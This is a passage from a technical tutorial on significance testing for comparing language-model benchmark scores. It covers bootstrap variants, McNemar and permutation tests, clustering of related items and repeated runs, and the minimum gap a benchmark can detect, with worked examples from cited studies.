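Koehn's experiments show the same effect for translation. He compared a Spanish–English system with a Danish–English one on 100 test sets of 300 sentences each. On the first set, the 95% interval for the Spanish system alone ran from 26.5 to 30.7, a width of more than 4 BLEU points. Across all 30,000 sentences, the Spanish system led by only 2.0 points. Even so, on 65 of the 100 sets, he could conclude from the paired bootstrap that the Spanish system was better.

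### From resamples to a p-value

Koehn concludes that system A is better "with 95% statistical significance" if it scores higher than B in at least 95% of resamples. In the worked example, A scores higher in about 92% of resamples with 105 discordant items and 98.6% with 45, so only the case with 45 meets the threshold.

If either model can be declared the winner, this rule has a false positive rate of about 10%, because two equally good models each have about a 5% chance of winning at least 95% of the resamples. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the losing model's share of resamples must be below 2.5%, or equivalently, twice that share must be below 5%. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* mixes the two standards. It calls a difference significant if the 95% interval excludes zero, but its p-values are one-sided, in the direction of whichever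 method did better.

A p-value should be calculated as if the true gap were zero, but Koehn's resamples centre on the observed gap. To centre them on the null hypothesis instead, the evaluator subtracts the observed gap from every item's difference, so that the differences average zero, and then resamples them. The p-value is the share of resampled gaps at least as far from zero as the observed gap, in either direction. NLP researchers associate this version with *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP* (Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein, 2012).

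The two versions use almost the same information. Subtracting the observed gap of 1.5 points from every difference lowers every resampled gap by 1.5 points. The centred version then counts gaps of at least 1.5 points in either direction, which were zero or less, or 3.0 or more, before centring. Koehn's count includes only the first group. If the resampled gaps are symmetric around the observed one, the two groups are the same size, and doubling Koehn's share gives the centred p-value.

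The third approach is to check whether the 95% percentile interval excludes zero. This check must agree with Koehn's count at the 2.5% threshold, because the lower end of the interval is above zero exactly when fewer than 2.5% of the resampled gaps are zero or less. For accuracy, all three approaches agree closely when there are many discordant items. They can diverge when there are few, or when a metric produces a skewed distribution of resampled gaps.

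Resamples can end in a tie because the gap changes in whole items. With 45 discordant items, B is ahead in just under 1% of resamples and tied in another 0.5%. The figures here count ties against the leading model, which is the cautious choice.

The number of resamples limits how small the p-value can be. If A wins all 1,000 resamples, it would be wrong to report a p-value of zero. A common formula, which *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* uses, is

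p = (1 + number of resamples that go against the observed result) / (1 + total number of resamples)

The smallest value this can give with 1,000 resamples is about 0.001.

A wins 98.6% of resamples, but that figure is not the probability that A is the better model. Bowyer and colleagues show how to compute such a probability with a Bayesian analysis.

### McNemar's test and the permutation test

When every score is 0 or 1, there are tests that need no resampling. McNemar's test dates from 1947 and uses only the discordant items. If the models are equally good, each discordant item is equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from even:

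χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The result is significant at the 5% level if χ² exceeds 3.84, which is 1.96 squared. A split of 60 to 45 gives 225/105, or 2.14, and a p-value of 0.14. A split of 30 to 15 gives 225/45, or 5.0, and a p-value of 0.025. The square root of χ² is the gap divided by its standard error, except that McNemar's test omits the small squared term from the variance because that term is zero under the null hypothesis.

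The exact form of the test uses the binomial distribution instead of the χ² approximation. For a split of 30 to 15, the probability of getting at least 30 heads in 45 fair coin flips is 0.018, and doubling it gives a p-value of 0.036.

The permutation test starts by assuming that the models are equally good in the strict sense that swapping their names on any item would make no difference. Under that assumption, the observed gap should look typical of the gaps that random swaps produce. Mitra (2026) describes the procedure in *Spark-LLM-Eval*, a system for running very large evaluations. The test randomly swaps the two models' labels on each item, recomputes the difference, and counts how often it exceeds the observed one. Swapping the labels flips the sign of an item's difference, which has no effect when both models got the item right or both got it wrong, because the difference is zero.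 Only the discordant items matter, and each has an equal chance of favoring either model. For right-or-wrong scores, the permutation test therefore simulates McNemar's exact test, much as the single-model bootstrap simulates the binomial formula.

| Method | 60 to 45 | 30 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Koehn's bootstrap share, doubled | 0.16 | 0.028 |
| Bootstrap centred on the null | 0.16 | 0.030 |
| McNemar's test | 0.14 | 0.025 |
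| McNemar's exact test, or permutation | 0.17 | 0.036 |

All the methods lead to the same conclusion in each case. *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a guide for machine translation researchers, cites a 2014 comparison on that field's metrics in which the paired bootstrap, the permutation test and other methods also appeared to agree in their conclusions.

When items earn partial credit, the bootstrap's null hypothesis can be true while the permutation test's is false. Suppose A scores 0.1 higher than B on 90% of items and 0.9 lower on the other 10%. Their averages are equal, so the bootstrap's null hypothesis is true. But swapping the models' names would change the pattern of differences, so the permutation test's null hypothesis is false. This can't happen with right-or-wrong scores, because if the averages are equal, A is the only one right exactly as often as B is, and the pattern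 is symmetric.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a Python library that reads a table of item scores and returns the gap, a bootstrap interval and a p-value from whichever test the user picks. For McNemar's test, it uses the exact form below 25 discordant items and the χ² form, with a correction that raises the p-value, at 25 or more. Mitra's system switches at 10. The library takes its interval from the bootstrap even when the p-value comes from another test, so the two can disagree slightly near the 5% threshold.

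### How often the tests are wrong

Kotawala measured the error rates of five tests: McNemar's test, its exact form, a version with a continuity correction, a "mid-p" version that makes the exact test less conservative, and the paired bootstrap. The simulations used 500-item benchmarks and five combinations of settings, with accuracies between 50% and 90% and varying overlap between the models. Each combination had 1,500 simulated comparisons. When the models were equally good, every test gave a false positive in close to 5% of comparisons. The largest deviation from 5% was 1.1 percentage points, and simulation error alone has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

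The tests differed more in how often they detected a real gap. Kotawala set the gaps so that, by the usual formula, a test should detect them 80% of the time. The median detection rate was 79% for McNemar's test, the mid-p version and the bootstrap, and 76% for the exact and continuity-corrected tests. In the least favourable setting, those last two were about 10 points from the 80% target. The exact test is conservative because b and c are whole numbers, so its p-value can take only certain values, and the effective cutoff is the largest of these below 5%.

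For ordinary accuracy on 500 or more items, there is little reason to choose between the bootstrap and a formula. Kotawala recommends the formula for right-or-wrong scores and the paired bootstrap for graded ones.

When the gap between two models is small, whether it is significant sometimes depends on the test. HellaSwag is a benchmark of 10,042 items in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. Gemma-7B led Llama-3-8B on it by 0.46 points. Only one of the two models was correct on 544 items, Gemma on 295 and Llama on 249. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054. Kotawala's paired bootstrap interval included zero. Of the seven pairs in his data with gaps of 2 points or less, this was the only one where the tests disagreed. For the other six, the difference was not significant under any of four tests.

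The normal interval for the gap runs from 0.003 to 0.913 points, so its lower end is about a third of one item above zero. For the bootstrap, the probability that a resample gives a gap of zero or less is about 2.54%, just over the 2.5% cut-off, so the lower end of the interval is exactly zero. With 10,000 resamples, however, about four random seeds in ten would put the lower end one item above zero. An evaluator could therefore find the same gap significant or not by choosing a test, or even a seed, after seeing the results. P-values of 0.049 and 0.054 are practically the same weak evidence. The safest course is to choose the test in advance and report the interval.

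The good results at 500 items don't extend to very small benchmarks. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of paired comparisons, every non-Bayesian interval they tried had coverage far below its intended level when there were few items.

For example, suppose models A and B answer 20 items and disagree on five, all of which only A gets right. Resampling can never produce an item that only B gets right, so no resampled gap is negative. Only 0.3% of resamples have a gap of zero, so the bootstrap interval lies entirely above zero. But the exact test gives a p-value of 0.0625, the probability that five fair coins all land the same way up. The exact test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six discordant items. The count of discordant items is worth checking even on a large benchmark, because two very similar models may disagree on only a handful of items.

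### When the item scores are not public

Companies often publish only overall accuracies, which rules out a paired test. Chandrahas instead compares nine models without pairing, using their accuracies on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, from the Llama 3 technical report. The analysis represents each model by a list of zeros and ones that matches its accuracy. After a correction for testing all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the accuracy ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant.

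Chandrahas calls three an upper bound, since a paired test would probably have been more sensitive. For example, the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o has an unpaired standard error of about 0.37 points, which gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.03. If the correlation between the two models' item scores were 0.7, as in the worked example with 105 discordant items, the standard error would be about 0.20 points. The gap would then be four standard errors and would remain significant after the correction.

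The other five gaps in the analysis all have the same corrected p-value, 0.0036. The gaps range from 1.5 to 6.2 points, so the evidence for them can't be equally strong. They share a p-value because 0.0036 is the smallest the tests could produce. With 9,999 random permutations, the p-value can't be lower than 1/10,000, and the correction for 36 tests multiplies that by 36.

Miller encourages evaluators of two or more models to publish the gap, its paired standard error and the correlation between the item scores. For right-or-wrong scores, publishing b and c, the counts of items that only one of the two models got right, would be just as good and would let readers repeat McNemar's test by hand.

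### Resamples are not observations

A bootstrap produces many accuracies for each model, which can be mistaken for data suitable for an ordinary significance test. Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues (2025) used them this way in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, a study of whether asking a model to reconsider its answer improves the result. They tested 32 configurations of models and settings on 100 mathematics problems, with each model at its default temperature. For each configuration, they computed the accuracy on 100 bootstrap resamples. They then compared every pair of configurations with Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, treating each configuration's 100 resampled accuracies as the data. Of the 496 pairs, 470 differed significantly at the 1% level.

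The t-test assumes that each number is an independent measurement, which would make the average of 100 numbers ten times as precise as one number, so it divides their standard deviation by 10. But the resampled accuracies all come from the same answers to the same 100 problems. Their standard deviation is already the standard error of the model's accuracy, and drawing more of them adds no information about the model. Dividing by 10 makes the uncertainty look ten times smaller than it is.

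If each model's accuracy has a standard error of s, the t-test uses a standard error of s × √(2/100), or 0.14s, for the gap between the averages. A gap of 0.28s is then significant at the 5% level, and a gap of 0.37s at the 1% level. For a model with 80% accuracy on 100 problems, s is 4 percentage points, so these thresholds are 1.1 and 1.5 points. A difference of two questions out of 100 would usually be significant at the 1% level.

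The false-positive rate is therefore high. Suppose two models are equally good but succeed on unrelated sets of problems. Their observed accuracies will still differ by chance, typically by more than s, and the difference will be significant at the 1% level in the t-test about 80% of the time. If their item scores have a correlation of 0.7, the rate is still about 64%. The evaluator can also make almost any gap significant by drawing more resamples. With 10,000 resamples per model, the 5% threshold falls to 0.03s.

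In the worked example with 1,000 items, this procedure gives a t-statistic of about 8 and a p-value so small that it would normally be taken as conclusive. It gives the same result whether there are 105 discordant items or 45, although the correct p-value is about 0.14 with 105 and 0.025 with 45. A t-test on the 1,000 item differences is valid, and its t-statistics of about 1.5 and 2.2 are in line with McNemar's test.

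On 100 problems, the exact test can reach the 1% level only with at least eight discordant items that all favour the same configuration, so no gap smaller than 8 points can be significant at that level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86% after one round of reconsidering its answers and 88% after three. Even if it solved all the same problems after three rounds as after one, plus two more, the p-value would be 0.5. With 32 configurations, many pairs must be within a few questions of each other, so 26 is almost certainly too few. Some of Butler and colleagues' findings hold regardless. Amazon's Nova Micro rose from 22% to 71% after one round, a 49-point gap that is significant by any of the tests above.

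A related mistake is to divide the standard deviation of the resampled scores by the square root of the number of resamples and call the result a standard error. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* prints that formula, with 1,000 resamples, but the standard errors in its tables can't have come from it. One accuracy is 66.90% with a standard error of 2.47 points. Under the formula, the resampled accuracies would have a standard deviation of 2.47 × √1,000, or about 78 points, but numbers between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above 50. The error is probably only in the printed formula, but a reader who copied it into code would get intervals about 32 times too narrow.

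## Choosing what to resample: items, groups of items and repeated runs

The bootstraps described so far resample single items, which is correct only if each item was sampled independently of the others. Many benchmarks don't meet this condition. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably miss several of the questions about it. MGSM's 2,500 items are 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages.

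A bootstrap should resample the units that were drawn independently. It imitates the making of a new benchmark, and making a new version of DROP would involve collecting new passages and writing a set of questions for each. Each resample of DROP should therefore consist of whole passages with all their questions.

As an extreme case, suppose the file in the earlier example, with 140 correct answers out of 200 and a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, contained five copies of every item. The model would then have 700 of 1,000 right, and a bootstrap that draws single items would give a standard error of 1.4 points, although the copies add no information. A bootstrap that draws from the 200 original items and includes all five copies of each item drawn would give 3.2 points again.

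Questions about the same passage fall between copies and independent items. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar scores within a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than scores from different groups, and 1 if they are identical. With m items in every group, the variance of the accuracy is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent items. Statisticians call this multiplier the design effect. In the copying example it is 5, so the standard error is √5 times as large.

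### The cluster bootstrap

Groups of related items that enter a benchmark together are called clusters. The cluster bootstrap changes only the drawing step of the ordinary one:

1. Sort the item scores into their clusters, such as one for each passage, and count the clusters.
2. Draw that many clusters at random with replacement, taking every item in a cluster each time it comes up.
3. Compute the accuracy of the resample as correct answers divided by items. If the clusters differ in size, the number of items will vary between resamples.
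4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say, 10,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

To compare two models, the evaluator keeps both models' scores in each cluster and records the gap in step 3.

Miller gives a formula that does the same job without resampling. Let s_ic be the score on item i in cluster c, s̄ the overall accuracy and n the number of items. Then

SE(clustered)² = (1/n²) × Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²

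The formula subtracts the overall accuracy from every score, sums these deviations within each cluster, squares each cluster's sum, adds the squares and divides by n². If the items in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations reinforce each other in the sum and the standard error grows. If the items are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the result is about the same as from the ordinary formula.

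Suppose a benchmark has 40 passages with five questions each. A model gets all five right on 20 passages and only one right on each of the other 20, so its accuracy is 60%, or an average of three right per passage. Each passage's score differs from that average by +2 or −2, so every squared difference is 4. The clustered standard error is √(40 × 4)/200, or 6.3 points, while the ordinary formula gives 3.5 points. A cluster bootstrap also gives about 6.3 points, because each draw picks a whole passage with an accuracy of either 100% or 20%.

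Miller computed naive and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column of the table, calculated from their ratios, shows the coverage of a nominal 95% interval that uses the naive standard error, assuming the clustered one is correct.

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Naive SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Coverage of naive interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
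| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 48% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 70% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 93% |

RACE-H, another reading test, has only three or four questions per passage, compared with about 16 in DROP. Dividing the number of items by the square of the ratio of clustered to unclustered standard error gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. This is about 1,030 for DROP and 2,890 for RACE-H, so RACE-H measures accuracy more precisely even though it has fewer items. The Llama 3 report's intervals for reading benchmarks ignore clusters, and Miller concludes that they are probably too narrow.

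Accounting for clustering can also change whether a gap is significant. In an example with invented scores, Miller compares a model that scores 75.3% on MGSM with one that scores 78.0%. In an unpaired test that treats the 2,500 items as independent, the gap is 2.3 standard errors, which is significant. With pairing and clustering, the standard error is 1.7 points and the interval runs from −6.1 to +0.7, which includes zero.

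For a gap between two models, the formula uses the differences between their scores, so difficulty that a passage poses equally to both cancels out. Clustering widens the interval only to the extent that one model's lead varies between clusters. The correction may therefore be smaller for a gap than for either model's accuracy.

A cluster can also be a set of comparisons that share the same source material. In *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote research proposals for 200 small groups of related papers. A judge model then compared every pair of proposals within each group, for six comparisons per group and 1,200 in total. Each proposal took part in three comparisons, so a single weak one could lose all three. Resampling the 200 groups instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the intervals for the models' ability scores by 11% to 27%. The models were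 far enough apart that all 10,000 resamples gave the same ranking either way.

### Fixed categories and the stratified bootstrap

BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, is also divided into groups, in this case 27 subtasks. But a new version built to the same plan would keep the 27 subtasks and change the questions. The subtasks are therefore fixed categories, and only the choice of questions within each one is random.

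The stratified bootstrap suits this case. It draws items with replacement separately within each category, so every resample has as many items from each category as the benchmark. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used it in *LoopAhead* to evaluate a method that speeds up text generation. Their test set had 20 questions from each BBH subtask, and they resampled questions within subtasks while keeping the competing methods paired on each question. They measured speed, but the procedure is the same for accuracy.

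Treating groups as clusters usually widens an interval, while treating them as fixed categories narrows it. For example, a benchmark might have ten subjects with 100 items each. If a model scores 90% in five subjects and 50% in the others, its overall accuracy is 70%.

| What the bootstrap draws | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Items within each subject (stratified) | 1.3 points |
| Items from the whole benchmark | 1.4 points |
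| Whole subjects (cluster) | 6.3 points |

The variance of a single item's score is 0.21, of which 0.17 comes from variation within subjects and 0.04 from the difference between easy and hard subjects. The stratified bootstrap leaves out the 0.04, because a new version would have the same five easy and five hard subjects. The cluster bootstrap allows for a new version with a different mix, such as seven hard subjects and three easy ones. Ignoring the fixed categories and using the ordinary bootstrap makes the interval only slightly too wide here.

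To decide between the two, an evaluator can ask which labels would change in a new version of the benchmark. A new version of MGSM would have different problems in the same ten languages, so the evaluator should resample problems and keep all ten translations of each.

### Are the subjects of MMLU-Pro a sample of subjects?

Kotawala compared the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten of the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters. He calls a pair unresolved if a benchmark of MMLU-Pro's size would have less than an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the observed one. Clustering raised the number of unresolved pairs from four to six.

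For most pairs, the differences between the two models' scores were hardly more alike within a subject than across subjects, with a median ρ of 0.001. But the subjects have 859 items on average, so even a small ρ can make the standard error much larger. Calme-2.4-rys-78b led Reflection-70B by 6.6 points, with a ρ of 0.036 and a design effect of 31.5. That lead is 14.6 standard errors if the items are treated as independent and 2.6 if they are clustered by subject, which is still significant but falls short of Kotawala's standard. With the same change, Reflection-70B's 1.9-point lead over Arcee-Blitz shrinks from 4.0 standard errors to 1.6.

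Whether these corrections are appropriate depends on the claim. A new edition of MMLU-Pro would presumably have the same subjects, so they look like fixed categories. For the claim that one model is better on this mix of subjects, the evaluator should resample items, ideally within subjects, and both leads are then clear. The cluster analysis fits the broader claim that the model would also lead in subjects the benchmark leaves out. Even for that claim, the 14 subjects are hard to regard as a random sample, especially as one is a catch-all category named "other".

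Kotawala presents the result as a sensitivity analysis, and it is useful as one. He attributes the large design effects to gaps that come mainly from particular subjects. A reader choosing a model would learn more from a table of the gap in each subject than from a wider interval around the average.

He also checked how stable the count of six is. Resampling the 14 subjects gave five or six unresolved pairs in 99.9% of resamples, and leaving out one subject at a time always gave five or six. The count therefore doesn't depend on one unusual subject. Because both checks use subjects as the clusters, they can't show whether subjects are the right clusters.

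Changing the definition of a cluster had a larger effect:

| Clusters | Unresolved pairs out of 9 |
|---|---|
| 14 random groups of items | 4 |
| 28 half-subjects | 5 |
| 14 subjects | 6 |
| 4 difficulty groups | 9 |

The random groups give the same result as no clustering, as expected. Splitting each subject in half lowers the count because it halves the cluster size m in the design effect. If ρ stays at 0.036, the design effect for the 6.6-point lead falls from 31.5 to about 16, which is enough to resolve that pair. However, physics questions in different halves are as closely related as those in the same half, so if subjects are clusters, half-subjects break the rule that clusters must be independent of each other.

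The difficulty groups are quarters of the benchmark, sorted by how many of the ten models got each item right. They can't serve as clusters, because the scores being tested determine which items are grouped together. In an extreme case, a model gets 700 of 1,000 independent items right, and the items are split into one group it got right and one it got wrong. Scores within each group are then identical, and the clustered formula gives a standard error of 29.7 points instead of 1.4. Sorting by the average of ten models has a weaker effect, but each model in a pair still contributes a tenth of the average used to sort its own items.

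A new benchmark also would not contain a random sample of difficulty quarters, since every benchmark has exactly four. If an evaluator knew the items' difficulty beforehand, for instance from human test-takers' results, the quarters would be fixed categories and the stratified bootstrap would apply.

### Averages over several benchmarks

Researchers often rank models by their average accuracy over several benchmarks. Resampling the items within each benchmark shows how much that average depends on the particular questions, while resampling whole benchmarks shows how much it depends on the choice of benchmarks.

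Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, did both for five models with a billion parameters and 11 benchmarks. They scored each answer option by the probability the model gave it, so the scores had no sampling noise, as with greedy decoding. TGTree, a model trained on text with its grammatical structure marked, had the highest average, 55.88%. Pause-2, which had meaningless pause tokens instead of the grammatical marks, averaged 55.80%.

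Resampling the 11 benchmarks gave an interval of 48.4% to 63.1% for TGTree's average score. Combining the published item-level intervals for those benchmarks gives a margin of only about ±0.9 points for the same average. The first interval is much wider because TGTree scores 38% on one benchmark and 75% on another, so its average depends heavily on which benchmarks are sampled.

The researchers also counted how often each model came first when all five were scored on the same resampled benchmarks. TGTree came first in 52% of resamples and Pause-2 in 42%. Without BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which TGTree led by 4.2 points, TGTree came first in 27% and Pause-2 in 67%. Their ranking therefore depends on whether BoolQ is in the suite, and a resample of 11 benchmarks leaves it out about 35% of the time. Resampling items also suggests a tie, since the gap of 0.08 points has a margin of roughly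 ±0.8.

The comparison with Terminal, the plain-text model, gave a different result. Terminal's interval of 46.4% to 60.3% overlaps most of TGTree's interval, but TGTree scored higher on all 11 benchmarks. TGTree therefore scores higher than Terminal in any resample of those benchmarks, so Terminal never came first.

Like the subjects of MMLU-Pro, the 11 benchmarks are not a random sample, and they aren't fully independent. MMLU-Redux is a corrected selection of MMLU questions, and two others are the easy and hard parts of the same science test. For a claim about this suite, the evaluator should resample items within each benchmark and average the resampled accuracies. Resampling benchmarks is useful for checking whether a ranking depends on one of them, and the researchers used it for that purpose.

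Bowyer and colleagues would go further and analyse each subtask of a large benchmark separately, because items from different subtasks don't come from the same distribution. This is sensible when one model's lead varies between subtasks, but it isn't necessary for an interval around the average, because the stratified bootstrap doesn't require subtasks to be alike.

### Repeated answers to the same item

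When an evaluator runs a model several times on every item, the answers to one item form a cluster. Indeed simulated five ways of resampling such data. The simulated model sorts inputs into four categories and is right 70% of the time. Each method is meant to produce a 95% confidence interval for that single-run accuracy. The table shows the results for 200 items.

| Runs per item | What the bootstrap draws | Coverage | Mean width |
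|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Items | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
| 5 | Items, then one of each item's runs | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
| 5 | Items with all their runs | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| 5 | Items, then runs within each item | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| 5 | Items, each with its most common answer | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

Drawing whole items with all their runs is the cluster bootstrap, and it gives the narrowest interval with the right coverage. To see why it works, recall that an item's score on one run is its expected score x_i plus a random part with variance σ_i². Averaged over k runs, the random part has variance σ_i²/k, so the variance of the accuracy on n items is

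(Var(x) + E[σ_i²]/k) / n

The observed item averages already vary both because some items are harder than others and because some got luckier runs. Drawing items with replacement reproduces both kinds of variation in the right amounts, so no second resampling stage is needed.

The scheme that also resamples the runs counts the random variation between runs nearly twice, once in the observed averages and again in the second draw, which makes its interval 31% wider than the cluster bootstrap's. The scheme that keeps one run per item gives the uncertainty of a single run's score, but the reported score is an average of five runs and so is more precise.

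Taking the most common answer across runs changes what the interval estimates. With two possible labels and three runs, if a model is right 70% of the time on every item, its majority answer is correct 78% of the time. The interval then settles around 78% and excludes 70%. For a product that takes a vote, the accuracy of the vote would be the right target.

None of the five schemes pools all the answers and treats them as separate items. Miller warns against this because answers to the same question aren't independent draws. Pooling makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is now the share of the total variance that lies between items. When the expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's earlier example, ρ is 1/3. The pooled 95% interval then has about 80% coverage with five runs per item and about 67% with ten. Coverage falls as runs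 are added because the interval keeps shrinking while the data noise stays the same.

Pooling would have done little harm in Indeed's simulation. Its ρ was only about 0.025, because category was the only property of an item that affected the chance of a right answer. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, which raises ρ and makes pooling more harmful and the second stage of resampling less harmful. At a ρ of 1/3, resampling runs within items would make the interval about 11% too wide instead of 31%.

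Different wordings of the same question form a cluster, just as repeated runs do. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, cite research in which models' answers changed with a question's phrasing, its formatting or the order of the options. They treat a benchmark score as evidence of an underlying ability. According to Kotawala, they offer a clustered bootstrap for the precision of that ability estimate, not for a test's power to detect a gap. He suggests combining such a bootstrap with his own method in place of the simpler design effect.

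Some benchmarks have nested data, such as passages with several questions, each answered several times. The evaluator then resamples whole passages, keeping each one's questions and answers together.

### Repeated greedy runs

Greedy decoding pushes ρ towards 1 because a model's answers to the same item hardly vary between runs. If five greedy runs are identical, pooling them counts every item five times, and the coverage of the pooled interval falls to about 62%. The cluster bootstrap gives the same interval as a single run.

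If the runs differ only slightly, the gain from repeating them is small. In the earlier example of numerical noise, where 100 of 1,000 items could go either way, one run had a standard error of 1.37 points. Five runs lower it to 1.29, while pooling the 5,000 answers as if they were independent would give 0.61.

Greedy reruns aren't always this similar, particularly when measuring a gap. Indeed set the temperature to 0 when it compared reasoning with direct answers on MMLU-Pro, but it reached the models through a service that could send each request to a different provider. For the difference between the two prompts, ρ ranged from about 0 to 0.89.

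With Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, reasoning raised accuracy by 42.3 points and ρ was 0.89. The same questions benefited on every run, so using five runs narrowed the interval by only 3%. With Qwen 3 8B, the two prompts differed by a point and ρ was 0.02. Both prompts usually gave the right answer, so subtracting one score from the other removed most of the stable variation between items and left mainly the changes between runs. Using five runs more than halved the width of this interval, which then ran from −1.6 to −0.4 points.

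An evaluator can predict the benefit from a small pilot. Compared with one run, k runs multiply the width of the interval by

√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

This factor can't fall below √ρ, however large k is. If repeated greedy runs in the pilot give nearly identical answers for both models, the compute is better used on more items. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent once the item is fixed. If a service caches its first answer and returns it for later requests, five requests would seem to show perfect agreement even though the model answered only once.

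### When there are few clusters

Cluster methods estimate how much clusters vary by comparing the clusters in the sample, so their precision depends on the number of clusters rather than the number of items. If a benchmark has 12,000 items in 14 subjects, and each subject is a cluster, the estimate is based on only 14 values.

They also tend to produce intervals that are too narrow in this situation. If the clusters are equal in size and their average scores follow a normal distribution, Miller's formula with the usual 1.96 gives coverage of about 94% with 30 clusters, 92% with 14 and 81% with four. For an average or a gap, an evaluator can correct the intervals in this idealized case by multiplying the standard error by √(G/(G − 1)), where G is the number of clusters, and replacing 1.96 with the matching value from Student's t distribution, which is 2.16 for 14 clusters. This doesn't correct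 further errors that uneven clusters or skewed averages can cause.

Indeed's cluster bootstrap kept close to 95% coverage for accuracy, but it had at least 100 clusters, one for each item. Indeed notes that Field and Welsh (2007) studied the method with far fewer clusters and found that it consistently underestimated the variance.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks whose questions come in clusters and found that, with little data, only a Bayesian method designed for clusters had the right coverage. The naive normal interval and Miller's clustered version did not. The Bayesian method assumes that each cluster has its own accuracy, which varies around the model's overall accuracy. It draws thousands of pairs of candidate values for the overall accuracy and the amount of variation, then weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of right answers in every cluster. The interval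 runs from the weighted 2.5th percentile of overall accuracy to the 97.5th.

The simulation's design favours the Bayesian method, as in their test of the Beta interval. With few clusters, the assumed distribution of the scatter also strongly influences the result, because the data provide little information about it. An evaluator with few passages can try a second prior to see whether the conclusion depends on the first, but only more passages will reduce the uncertainty much.

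## How small a gap a benchmark can resolve

In the earlier comparison on 1,000 items, a gap of 1.5 points was significant when the models disagreed on 45 items but not when they disagreed on 105. Before running the models, an evaluator can estimate how large a true gap must be for the benchmark to probably detect it. The estimate depends on the number of items and how often the two models disagree.

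### The sample-size formula

Power is the probability that a test detects a true gap of a given size. Under greedy decoding, this probability is over which items are drawn for the benchmark. If both models were run on many benchmarks of the same size, each with newly drawn items, power would be the share of benchmarks on which the gap was significant. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

Let σ² be the variance of the item differences, so that the standard error of the gap is σ/√n. An observed gap is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. When the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap falls short of that threshold half the time, so the power is only 50%. Since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean, 80% power takes a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting the gap equal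 to 2.80σ/√n and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / gap²

Solving for the gap instead gives the smallest true gap that a benchmark of n items would detect with 80% power:

minimum detectable gap = 2.80 × σ / √n

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many items. If the items come in clusters, σ² has to be the clustered variance.

Miller uses σ² = 1/9 and a gap of 3 points in an example. The formula gives 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 items, and he suggests that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000. He takes the 1/9 from his illustration of pairing, but his formula there gives 1/12, which would require about 727 items. Both figures are rough guides, because σ² varies a great deal between pairs of models. For right-or-wrong scores, σ² is almost equal to the share of discordant items, so 1/9 corresponds to models that disagree on about 11% of items.

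In the 1,000-item comparison, σ² is about 0.045 with 45 discordant items and 0.105 with 105. Detecting a true gap of 1.5 points with 80% power would take about 1,560 items in the first case and 3,660 in the second. With 1,000 items, the smallest gaps detectable at that power are 1.9 and 2.9 points, respectively.

With 45 discordant items, the 1.5-point gap was significant even though it is smaller than the minimum detectable gap of 1.9 points, because significance requires a gap of only 1.96 standard errors, or 1.3 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, warns against treating the minimum detectable gap as a significance threshold. If the true gap is 1.5 points, about 61% of new 1,000-item benchmarks with this rate of disagreement would give a significant result, compared with about 31% at a rate of 105 discordant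 items.

Averaging several sampled answers per item also lowers the minimum detectable gap. In Miller's example with 198 items, sampling ten answers per item instead of one lowers it from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repeating a greedy run lowers it very little.

### Why significant gaps are often too large

Suppose the true gap is 1.0 point and its standard error is 0.67 points, as with 45 discordant items out of 1,000. An observed gap must reach 1.3 points to be significant, so every significant result in favour of the better model overstates its lead by at least 30%. About 32% of such benchmarks would give such a result, with an average observed gap of about 1.75 points.

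Statistically significant gaps tend to overestimate the true gap, because a gap is more likely to reach significance when the benchmark's items happen to favour the better model. The overestimate shrinks as power rises, and averages about 12% at 80% power. A bootstrap interval doesn't correct it, because the interval is centred on the observed gap.

If researchers publish mainly significant results from small benchmarks, the published gaps will tend to be too large. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that many test sets in language processing were too small to detect the modest improvements researchers reported on them. A significant improvement on such a test set may be real, but it will probably be smaller on a larger benchmark.

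### Estimating how often models disagree

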